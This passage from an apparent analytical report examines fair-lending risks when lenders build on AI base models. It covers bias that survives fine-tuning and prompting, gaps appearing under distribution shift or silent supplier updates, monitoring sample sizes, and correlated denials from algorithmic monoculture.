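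The size of the bias can change even when the correlation is high. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt cut the average bias from 22% to 10% while the pattern across occupations remained. More bias survives prompting than fine-tuning, which is unsurprising because prompting doesn't change the model's weights.

| | Model | Adaptation | Task | Result |
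|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Word embeddings | New application built on top | Pronouns, hate speech | Internal bias did not reliably predict gaps |
| Steed and colleagues | RoBERTa | Fine-tuning | Occupations, toxic comments | Correcting the base model had little effect |
| Salman and colleagues | Image models | Retraining the last layer or all layers | Recognising objects and faces | Planted bias often survived |
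| Wang and Russakovsky | Image models | Retraining all layers | Recognising objects and facial features | Bias could survive, but new data could correct it |
| Arzaghi and colleagues | Three language models | Fixed model or fine-tuning | Employment, income, credit | Correcting the base model narrowed most gaps slightly |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Four language models | Prompting | Pronouns, answering questions | Pattern of bias mostly survived |

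In newer models, too, what a model associates with a group can differ from how it treats that group. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models to guess people's social status from Chilean surnames, then to score otherwise identical candidates for opportunities such as jobs and research fellowships. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned high status a probability 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet scored the candidates almost identically. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and treatment was 0.20 and not statistically significant. Eight models are too few to rule out a stronger link, but a lender should not choose a supplier based on a stereotype test alone.

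### Tracing a gap by changing the base model

A lender can test where a gap comes from by changing only the base model and keeping its own data and adaptation the same. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a similar design to study cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same options are reworded. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets and repeated each combination three times.

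Fine-tuned models that shared a base model had more similar biases than those that shared fine-tuning data. The researchers scored each grouping from −1 to 1, where a higher score means that models resemble their own group more than the other one. Grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so models in the same group still differed in many ways. The biases tested were unrelated to loan applicants, but a lender could use the same design.

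The lender would fine-tune each base model on the same records and test it on the same new applicants. It should set each model's cut-off so that all the models approve the same share of applicants overall. Otherwise, a lenient model could appear fairer because it approves nearly everyone, as the Llama models did in the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues. The lender should also compare the models' accuracy, since a model that approves people at random would show no gap in approval rates between groups.

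In the invented example below, four lenders use base model A, and each has an approval gap of eight percentage points. Each lender tries base model B, then repeats the tests of both models after correcting its own records.

| Lender | A, original records | B, original records | A, corrected records | B, corrected records | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | Base model A |
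| Second | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | The lender's records |
| Third | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | Both, and either is enough |
| Fourth | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | A flaw in both models, or real differences in finances |

The third lender would be misled if it changed only the base model. The gap would barely move, so the lender might blame its records, but correcting only the records would barely move the gap either. The lender has to change both at once to see that each can produce the gap on its own.

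The fourth lender can't tell from these figures whether both models share a flaw or applicants' finances explain the gap. Its correction may also have missed the real problem in its records. It could add a conventional model that uses no base model, or have staff check the information the base models extract from applications.

Small differences might only reflect chance in training. Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases were close to zero in one run and much larger in another, even with the same model and data. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and the lender trains each model k times, then

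standard error of the difference between two average gaps = √(2s² ÷ k)

With a standard deviation of one point and three runs per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.8 points. The first lender's six-point improvement is far larger than that, but the third lender's one-point improvement from changing the base model could be due to chance. The formula doesn't account for chance variation in which applicants were in the test, so the lender would still need to test enough applicants.

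Even a clear result can trace a flaw only to the base model as a whole, not to a particular stage of its training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, compared stages of training in Olmo 3, whose developer publishes versions from each stage. They asked for arbitrary choices, such as a random butterfly, and looked for answers that a model kept repeating. Answers that kept recurring when the question was reworded appeared for 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of training. Repeated answers that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of questions.

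Further fine-tuning reduced the share of answers that persisted after rewording by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for the others. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same holds for gaps between groups. If it does, a lender could get an early clue to a gap's source by rewording its prompt in many ways, because a gap that remains would be more likely to come from pretraining. The researchers could trace only a small fraction of the answers to a particular training example, even with access to the fine-tuning data.

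### Searching across model families

A lender can also look for a less discriminatory alternative by changing the base model. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) propose a "horizontal search", in which a lender compares different types of algorithm before choosing one. The more common "vertical search" keeps the same type of algorithm and varies its settings. Most of the team work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which is challenging the CFPB's new rule.

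They apply the idea to mortgage records from 2021. The lender first decides how to measure its goals, such as expanding access to credit and limiting harm to minority borrowers, then plots how each algorithm balances them. They argue that organisations can afford this search even if they can't afford to retrain thousands of models.

Their "families" are types of algorithm that a lender trains on its own data, not base models from different suppliers. But the same reasoning supports a search across base models. A vertical search only tests versions built on the same base model, so it would never replace a faulty one. In the invented example, the first lender can use base model B as evidence that A caused most of the gap, and can consider replacing A with B if B predicts repayment about as well.

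Changing supplier would cost more than changing a setting, because the lender would have to sign a new contract and validate the new system. It's unclear whether a court would consider changing supplier a reasonable alternative. As with any search, the lender should also confirm that the gap is also smaller for new applicants.

### When no better base model is available

If only a few suppliers meet a lender's needs, or all their models have the same flaw, the lender can still try to correct its own fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with photographs of household objects from around the world. A model pretrained mostly on images from wealthier regions recognised 8.4% of the objects, and one pretrained on a more diverse collection recognised 13.1%. In both cases, 10% of the 128 fine-tuning photographs came from the diverse collection. Increasing that share to 20% raised the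 first model's recognition rate to 21.7%, so better fine-tuning data helped more than a better base model.

For a base model that misreads payslips from small employers, the equivalent would be a few hundred such payslips with the correct incomes entered by hand. This is practical because someone can check each income against the payslip. It's much harder for predictions of default, because it may take years to learn whether the borrower defaults.

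With an open model, the lender could also correct the base model and combine that with corrected data, but it would need to retest each version because the results on German Credit were mixed. Only the supplier can correct a closed base model. Arzaghi and colleagues argue that developers should share the responsibility, partly because one correction to a base model can serve many later uses.

Dropping the base model would not necessarily make a lender's decisions fairer. On the employment data, logistic regression without a language model had a gap of 21.5 points in positive predictions. Adding the internal numbers of an uncorrected language model reduced the gap to between 7.1 and 8.4 points and raised accuracy from 70% to about 75%. A lender should therefore run the same outcome test on the replacement before switching to it.

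## Models that pass a fairness test and fail when the applicants change

An outcome test covers only the people who applied while it ran. If later applicants differ, for example because the economy weakens or more people take up new kinds of work, an approval gap can open even if nobody has changed the model.

### A gap that appears when jobs change

Suppose a lender uses a base model to read bank statements, and the model often misreads irregular income. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every applicant is creditworthy. The lender approves 90% of those with salaries but only 60% of gig workers, such as delivery drivers, whose pay varies from week to week. At first, 10% of the applicants in each of two groups do gig work, so the approval rate in both groups is

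0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%

and the AIR is 1.00. Some time later, half the applicants in the protected group do gig work. Their approval rate falls to 75% while the other group's stays at 87%, which gives an AIR of 0.86. The model treats salaried and gig workers exactly as it did before.

| Gig workers' share of the protected group | Group's approval rate | Approval gap | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
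| 10% | 87% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 15% | 85.5% | 1.5 points | 0.98 |
| 30% | 81% | 6 points | 0.93 |
| 50% | 75% | 12 points | 0.86 |

The AIR drops below 0.90 once gig workers make up more than 39% of the group, and below 0.80 at 68%. If gig work spread equally in both groups, the AIR would stay at 1.00 no matter how many creditworthy people the lender refused.

The lender could have found this flaw in its original data by comparing approval rates for the two types of income, which differ by 30 points. It could then have used those two rates to calculate the AIR for any future mix of jobs. But it couldn't tell from an AIR of 1.00 that income type was the comparison to make. And among real applicants, a lower approval rate for gig workers might reflect higher risk, so staff would have to check the model's income figures against the bank statements.

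### What can change

Researchers classify distribution shifts by what has changed. In a covariate shift, applicants' characteristics change, but people with the same characteristics are as likely to repay as before. The spread of gig work in the example is a covariate shift. In a concept shift, the link between characteristics and repayment changes. A recession might do this by making an income of $50,000 less secure. In a demographic shift, the groups' shares of the applicants change, for example because a lender starts advertising to older people.

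Not all of these affect the AIR. A fixed model bases its decisions on applicants' characteristics, so its approval gap stays the same if the mix of characteristics within each group stays the same. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives this condition formally. If a recession makes gig workers default more often, the AIR won't change until the lender retrains its model or different people start to apply, although the lender may now be approving the wrong people. The AIR also stays the same if more Black people apply but they resemble earlier Black applicants.

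### Census data across states and years

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census data to study how a model's gaps between groups change in new places and later years. They built datasets for the 50 states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers trained a model on one state, tested it on the other 49, and measured the racial gap in the share of people predicted to earn that much, which is the equivalent of a gap in loan approvals.

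The results were unpredictable. Both the gap and the model's accuracy could get better or worse in a new state. The researchers then set different cut-offs for each racial group so that the gap disappeared in the state where they had trained the model, but it could reopen elsewhere. (A lender could not copy this correction, because using a different cut-off for each race is disparate treatment.)

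Another correction, which alters the data before training, worked better when the researchers applied it separately in each state. It cut the gap between white and Black people from 16.9 to 14.0 percentage points with state-by-state models, but only from 17.7 to 16.6 with one national model. A lender that operates in many states may therefore need to search for alternatives in each state where it has enough applicants.

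The passage of time did less harm. A model trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its racial gap hardly changed, and a model corrected in 2014 still met the standard four years later. This is somewhat reassuring for lenders that test once a year. But the US economy grew throughout that period, and a national average can hide changes within states. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) reports that when models were trained on single states using the same census data, the gap between men and women could widen between 2014 and 2018.

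### Medical models moved to a new setting

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from an American service that diagnoses patients remotely. The model's accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other cases from the same service, but by as much as 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

The researchers compared the two sets of cases to find out why. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40. Some conditions were more common among them, and the photographs differed too, even for patients of similar age with the same condition. They call this a compound shift because several things change at once. Most methods for keeping a model fair in a new setting assume that only one thing changes.

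Their other model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. The team trained it on patients in a hospital's general units and then tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units. Accuracy differed between age groups by about seven points in both places, but patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac ones.

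The team then corrected the model using data from the general units. This cut the age gap there from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units the gap grew to 11.4 points. A less discriminatory alternative could fail in the same way if a lender chose it based on one set of applicants and then used it on another.

These are gaps in diagnostic accuracy, so their size is weak evidence about loan approvals. But both large failures involved age, which ECOA protects and which lenders may not be checking. One engineer told Black and colleagues that fair lending tests of credit models mostly cover race and sex, because regulators have accepted that.

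### A limit on how far a gap can grow

Chen and colleagues worked out how much worse an approval gap can become if the applicants change only by a limited amount. For two groups and a covariate shift, the limit is

new gap ≤ old gap + the sum over both groups of √[β(1 − β) × V]

where β is the group's approval rate in the original test and V measures how much the group has changed. To calculate V, the lender divides the new share of each kind of applicant by the old share, then takes the variance of these ratios across the original applicants.

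In the gig work example, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 for gig workers and 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 for salaried workers, which gives a V of about 1.78. The approval rate was 0.87 and the other group did not change, so the new gap is at most √(0.87 × 0.13 × 1.78), or 45 percentage points. The actual gap is 12 points.

The limit is loose because it is based only on the group's overall approval rate, so it must cover the case where almost everyone the lender refuses belongs to the growing part of the group. A lender that knows the approval rates for salaried and gig workers can replace β(1 − β) with the variance of those two rates, 0.0081, which lowers the limit to exactly 12 points. The formula is therefore most useful to a lender that already knows which characteristic matters.

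The researchers derived a separate limit for label shift, in which the share of people who would repay changes but those who would repay look the same as before, and so do those who would default. Here the gap can grow by at most

the sum over both groups of B × |T − F|

where B is the change in the share of the group who would repay, T is the approval rate among those who would repay, and F is the approval rate among those who would default. If a model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default, and one group's repayment rate falls by 10 points, the gap can grow by at most 5 points. A more accurate model has a larger difference between T and F, so its approval gap can be more sensitive to this kind of change.

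Both results assume that the model stays fixed and that the lender can put an upper bound on how much each group will change. Chen and colleagues compared the limits with real changes in 1.6 million census records. The limit for label shift was higher than the actual change in the gap over time, but of the same order of magnitude. The limit for covariate shift was informative only at some approval cut-offs for moves between states. The two limits also can't simply be added together for a compound shift, which both medical models encountered. A lender could use the limits to check whether a small, predictable change is safe, but they would be little help to a lender entering a new market.

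### Evidence from lending

Less is known about how fairness changes over time in credit. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) refers to only a small body of work on distribution shift in credit scoring, and the examples it describes are not about gaps between groups. The Upstart monitor tested an alternative model on later loans, but it compared accuracy, not approval rates.

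John (2025) points out in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* that a variable that once seemed neutral can become correlated with race or gender as borrowers change. In the gig work example, type of income is unrelated to an applicant's group at first, but becomes correlated with it once half of one group does gig work. A lender's check for proxy variables can therefore go out of date too.

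A lender's own decisions can also change its future applicants. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lending model that approves two groups at equal rates at launch, although one group has lower credit scores on average. If more of that group's borrowers then default, their scores fall further and the model refuses more of them the next time they apply. Approval rates that were equal at launch can thus become unequal without any outside change.

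The best evidence on lending for base models comes from the five-state mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. In Georgia, the Llama model adapted for finance showed no significant gap in denials between Hispanic and white areas. In New York, it denied 50.4% of the applications when the prompt described a Hispanic area and 37.3% when it described a white one. The model and prompt were identical in both states, so the larger gap in New York must have come from differences in the applications or the areas.

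The clean result in Georgia is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had only 57 pairs of applications for Hispanic areas there, too few to rule out a substantial gap. A lender whose model passed a small pilot in Georgia before expanding to New York would not know whether the model was fair in Georgia or the pilot was too small to detect a gap.

### When the supplier changes the model

The applicants can also stay the same while the supplier changes the base model, and the lender may not find out.

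Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same fairness test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Language models from five suppliers read pitches from start-ups and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The three rounds used about 248,000 requests in all.

By the following September, the suppliers had retired two of the four models in the first round, and Facchini could no longer reach a third through the same service. The fourth was still available under the same name, but it gave a significantly different pattern of results. The advantage it gave founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its earlier size. The retired models' successors favoured the same founders, but by different amounts. In one, the advantage appeared in whether the model invested at all instead of in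 how much it invested.

The direction of the bias was therefore more stable than its size. That helps a lender decide what to look for in a new version, but fair lending thresholds depend on size. AIRs of 0.92 and 0.88 can reflect bias in the same direction, but only the second would prompt a search for alternatives under the 0.90 threshold. The test involved investments rather than loans. University is also not a protected characteristic, though both Upstart and Earnest faced complaints about how their models used applicants' colleges.

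A change of supplier or version would matter less if lenders had enough warning to retest. Facchini found that suppliers promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model, and that they missed their own deadlines in both cases that could be checked. By comparison, New York City's law on hiring software lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year. Earnest's settlement is better in this respect because it requires extra tests after events such as a model update, though a lender can comply only if it knows about the update.

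Some suppliers let customers choose a fixed version of a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way to stay on one of them. Two published a list of which version each general model name currently refers to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

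Even a fixed version may behave differently over time, because the supplier can change the safety filters or hidden instructions that surround it. None of the nine companies published enough information for an outsider to confirm that it was serving the model it had evaluated. A large bank might get more information through a private contract, which a review of public documents would not show.

An update can also make a model worse on individual cases even as its average performance improves, according to earlier research cited in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). The paper adds that suppliers rarely disclose what has got worse. An update to the bank statement reader could, for example, raise the approval rate for salaried workers from 90% to 95% but lower it for gig workers from 60% to 50%.

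| | AIR before the update | AIR after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Lender where 10% of both groups do gig work | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lender where 50% of the protected group and 10% of the other group do gig work | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The first lender would see its approval rate rise from 87% to 90.5% in both groups and conclude that the update was an improvement. The second would be at the edge of the four-fifths threshold. Neither lender could therefore rely on a supplier's own fairness test, even one run on real loan applications.

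A lender also cannot assume that newer models are fairer. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) asked five generations of OpenAI models to invent characters and measured how closely their traits followed stereotypes. On most of the dimensions tested, bias fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o but often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) compared four generations, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and found that explicit bias declined while implicit bias in the models' decisions persisted or grew. Neither paper tested lending, but both suggest that a lender needs to retest after an upgrade as well as after a setback.

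### Monitoring decisions after launch

The obvious reply to all of this is to keep measuring. A lender can recalculate its AIR every month, but it needs enough decisions to distinguish a real change from chance. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d, at the usual significance threshold, it needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

applicants in each group, where p is the average approval rate of the two groups.

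| Approval gap in the gig work example | AIR | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 0.86 | 170 |
| 6 points | 0.93 | 600 |
| 1.5 points | 0.98 | 8,400 |

A lender with 60 protected-group applicants a month would need about three months to detect the 12-point gap, and would refuse creditworthy gig workers during that time. It would need ten months to detect the 6-point gap. These figures also assume that the lender knows each applicant's group and that the two groups are the same size.

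Frequent checking also creates false alarms. Even if there is no real gap, each monthly test has about a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, so the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is about 46%. The lender can use a stricter threshold, but it will then take longer to notice a real change.

It can get an earlier warning by watching the applicants instead of the decisions. Many lenders use the population stability index, which John also used. For each kind of applicant, the lender calculates

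(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

and adds up the results. John treated a total above 0.25 as a meaningful change. In the gig work example, the index for the protected group is 0.88, far above that level. But if the protected group makes up 20% of all applicants, the share of gig workers among applicants as a whole rises only from 10% to 18%, and the index is 0.05. A lender that monitored everyone together would see almost nothing. It has to calculate the index separately for each group, and it has to record income type in the first place.

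The lender can also tell a change in the model from a change in the applicants by regularly sending the model the same fixed set of test applications. If the answers change by more than normal random variation, the supplier has probably altered something. If the answers stay the same while the AIR on live decisions falls, the cause is more likely to be the applicants or another part of the lending process. Facchini recommends that every model response identify the version that produced it, which would make the cause easier to confirm.

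Monitoring repayments is much slower. A lender that defines default as three missed payments in the first year cannot judge all of its January approvals until the following January, and by then the supplier may have retired the model that made them. Until then, the lender has to measure the approval gap on current applicants and accuracy on older borrowers. Laufer and colleagues showed that combining data in this way can make a useless model look perfect.

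Repayment records would also never reveal the flaw in the gig work example, because the applicants it harms never get loans. Defaults would be useful only if the base model overstated some applicants' incomes, leading the lender to approve loans they could not afford.

### Testing with fewer queries

Frequent retesting would be easier if each test needed fewer applications. In active auditing, the tester chooses each new query based on the answers so far, instead of drawing applications at random. Hartmann and colleagues train two stand-ins for the model under test. Both have to match the answers the real model has already given, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The tester next queries the cases on which the two disagree most, since those answers will narrow the range of possible gaps fastest.

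The researchers compared this with random sampling balanced across groups. They used the AUC to measure how well a model ranked people or texts in each group, then counted the queries each method needed to estimate the gap between groups to within a set distance of its true value.

| Model tested | Allowed error | Active auditing | Balanced random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector with a bias added on purpose | 0.02 | 144 queries | 5,956 queries |
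| Same detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, matching biographies to occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Same model | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving was smaller for the commercial model, and modest at the looser standard. The method also requires knowing the correct answer for each case. For a loan application, this means knowing whether the applicant repaid, so active auditing does not shorten the wait to see who defaults.

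Queries are not the main expense for most lenders. A lender can run thousands of stored applications through a base model fairly cheaply, but it can't speed up the arrival of new kinds of applicants. Active auditing would help more with repeated tests after supplier updates, or where a regulator or advocacy group has limited access to a model.

Any tester also needs applications that resemble those of current applicants. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out that a measured gap depends on the people as well as the model, and that a disparity affecting very few people hardly changes the gap. Any finite outcome test can miss rare behaviour on untested inputs.

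Ajarra and Basu also consider a model's owner who gives false answers during an audit to hide a gap. Their method can still estimate the gap if the owner falsifies each comparison with a probability below one half, though it needs more queries. A lender auditing its supplier could make such tampering harder by mixing test applications with real ones, so that the supplier can't easily tell them apart.

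## Several lenders relying on the same base model

Even a lender that retests after every update sees only its own decisions. Suppose five lenders each deny 20% of the applicants in both of two groups, so each has an AIR of 1.00. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five deny the same person is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 0.03%. If their decisions are identical, the chance is 20%. Out of 10,000 people who apply to all five, that is the difference between about three who get no loan and 2,000.

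Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes a common worry that if every lender uses one algorithm, applicants it scores badly could be locked out of the market. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems and adds that base models could make shared errors more likely.

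### Between independent and identical decisions

Even a small overlap greatly increases the share of applicants whom every lender denies. Suppose one base model's output determines all five lenders' decisions for 10% of applicants, such as those with handwritten payslips, and the lenders decide independently about everyone else. About 2% of applicants would then be denied by all five lenders, more than 60 times as many as under full independence.

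But lenders can also deny the same applicants without sharing a model. Suppose 20% of applicants have weak finances, and each of five lenders independently denies 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. All five lenders then deny 1.6% of applicants, simply because some applicants are riskier.

| How the lenders decide (each denies 20%) | Applicants whom all five deny |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.03% |
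| Independently, but some applicants are riskier | 1.6% |
| A shared model settles 10% of cases | 2.0% |
| Identically | 20% |

The overlap can also differ between groups. If the lenders make identical decisions about the protected group but independent ones about the other group, 20% of the protected group and 0.03% of the other group cannot borrow from any of them. Each lender's AIR is still 1.00, so none of them has a gap to investigate.

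### Sharing data and sharing a base model

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems built from the same components fail the same people. They measured this with a ratio:

share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

The expected value is 1 if failures are independent. If a denial counts as a failure, the five lenders with identical decisions score 0.2 ÷ 0.00032, or 625.

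The first experiments tested the effect of shared training data, using the German Credit dataset and US census records. For each person, several models predicted different things, such as whether a loan was good or bad and whether it was above a certain size. The models were trained either on the same records or on separate records from the same dataset. Sharing records generally made the models fail the same people more often, although their error rates were nearly the same either way. In the census data, the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1, so a test that compared only groups would have missed most of the effect.

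Sharing a base model gave mixed results. The researchers built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some used CLIP, a base model trained on images and text, and others learned from the photographs alone. The models without CLIP overlapped most in their failures, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that CLIP's broader training kept the models that used it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

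The adaptation method also mattered. Models built by training only a simple classifier on the output of an unchanged CLIP overlapped more than models built by fine-tuning all of CLIP. The same was true of RoBERTa on four text tasks, though that experiment included no models built without a base model for comparison and could measure overlap only between groups. Prompting may also preserve more of the overlap than fine-tuning does, just as it preserves more bias, but the experiment did not test prompts. Its models also predicted different things, whereas competing lenders all predict the same thing.

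### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Using different suppliers may not make lenders' decisions independent. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three competing commercial AI services on each of eleven datasets of text, images and speech. The services came from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In every dataset, all three services failed on the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If those errors were independent, all three services would have been wrong on the same 2.7% of recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%.

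Improvements to one service did little to reduce the number of items that every service got wrong. When Amazon updated its sentiment analysis, it corrected 78 items that all three services had got wrong on one dataset, but it also introduced 78 new errors that all three shared. A lender's supplier could likewise report better accuracy after an update while just as many applicants were turned down by every lender.

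The researchers also compared two skin-disease models with two dermatologists on 656 images. The dermatologists' failures overlapped more than the models' did, so replacing AI with people would not necessarily give applicants more independent chances. On images of the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected if their failures were independent. On the lightest skin, they did so 1.5 points less often than expected. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone. Overlap between models can therefore differ between groups, though this evidence comes from only two models. The researchers could not test whether shared components caused any of these patterns, because the companies disclose too little about their systems.

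Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 13% | 33% |

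Among the 349 models, agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher when two models shared an underlying architecture and 6.6 points higher when they came from the same company, after adjusting for other factors. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. If lenders all choose the best models available, their errors may become more alike.

Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who used language models to rank CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Drawing all the models from one company raised this share only slightly. If every employer used the same model, 75% would get none. Using several models instead of one therefore left far fewer applicants without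 an interview, but still far more than independent choices would.

These results depend on what counts as surprising agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. In the larger collection, some remained and seemed to be related to the models' developer or family.

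Their method can also miss errors that models have in common. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation vanished because the calculation attributed the models' shared mistakes to hard questions. Similarly, if every lender in a study used the same base model, the applicants the model misjudged would look weak.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But forecast errors correlate partly because every forecast is compared with the same outcome. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw. Similarly, two lenders could both lose money on a borrower who unexpectedly fell ill.

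### What hiring data adds

There seems to be no study of linked decisions by lenders using the same base model. The closest evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants through online games. Pymetrics trained conventional models for each client rather than using a base model, but it reused an applicant's game results across employers.

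Of the people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, significantly more than would be expected if its decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Applying more widely did help, and each of the 939 sampled applicants would have passed at least 52 of the 495 models tested.

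The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 fictitious applications were sent to 108 large companies. In that experiment, the rate of repeated rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier experiment's CVs were meant to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

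The same data shows that market-wide figures can hide gaps at individual firms. Across all positions, Black applicants were selected at 0.90 times the rate of white applicants, above the four-fifths threshold. But 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80. A regulator would need to check each lender separately as well as the market as a whole.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested language models from ten companies before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose between two candidates for a job. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Random choices would have excluded about 1% of candidates, but the models excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

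Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which may be an improvement. But the models also became less favourable to older candidates. After post-training, exclusion averaged 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one. Ten suppliers therefore gave older candidates less protection than one would expect from that many.

*Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) used language models as borrowers. Three model families supplied equal numbers of borrowers, yet Llama accounted for 86% of the tokens bought on credit. When every borrower saw the same menu of actions, debt also shifted towards whichever action was listed first. The experiment did not involve lenders' decisions, but it suggests that the number of suppliers is a poor measure of diversity and that a shared prompt can also make decisions more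 alike.

### Why the harm may be smaller

Lenders already rely on the same credit bureau records, and often on the same scores, so the effect of a shared base model should be compared with the overlap that already exists in their denials. Suppose each of the five lenders denies 20% of applicants, including the same 15% because of a shared credit score. Using the same base model for the remaining decisions can then raise the share denied by all five by at most five percentage points. However, US consumers can see their credit reports and dispute errors in them, whereas an applicant may never learn how a base model misread a bank statement.

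Lenders may also use the same prediction differently, as Upstart's partner banks did with their different maximum rates. If five lenders share a score but their cut-offs deny 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of applicants, the lowest-scoring 10% are the only applicants all five deny. Different prompts, fine-tuning data and sources of information could reduce the overlap in denials further.

If five lenders share a correct prediction that an applicant could not afford a loan, refusing it is not a fault and may spare that person a debt. But repayment records can't show whether the lenders were right, because none of them made the loan, so independent opinions are useful. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) shows in a model that firms judging applicants independently can collectively choose almost as if they knew everyone's true value, even though each firm's judgement is noisy.

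Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that sharing an algorithm need not exclude more people. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, however the employers rank them. They extend this to lending because lenders have limited money and borrowers can take on only so much debt. The argument does not hold if every lender approves anyone above a fixed score, because more people then get a loan when lenders score applicants independently. A fixed score probably describes many lenders better than a fixed number of loans does, at least in the short run.

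They also point out that bias may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many, and that competitors can profit from good applicants whom a shared algorithm rejects. A lender would first need a way to identify those applicants. People whom the shared algorithm rates highly may also benefit. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when employers shared a model, because they had more offers to choose from. Similarly, borrowers with five offers could pick the cheapest loan.

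### Evidence that could reveal the problem

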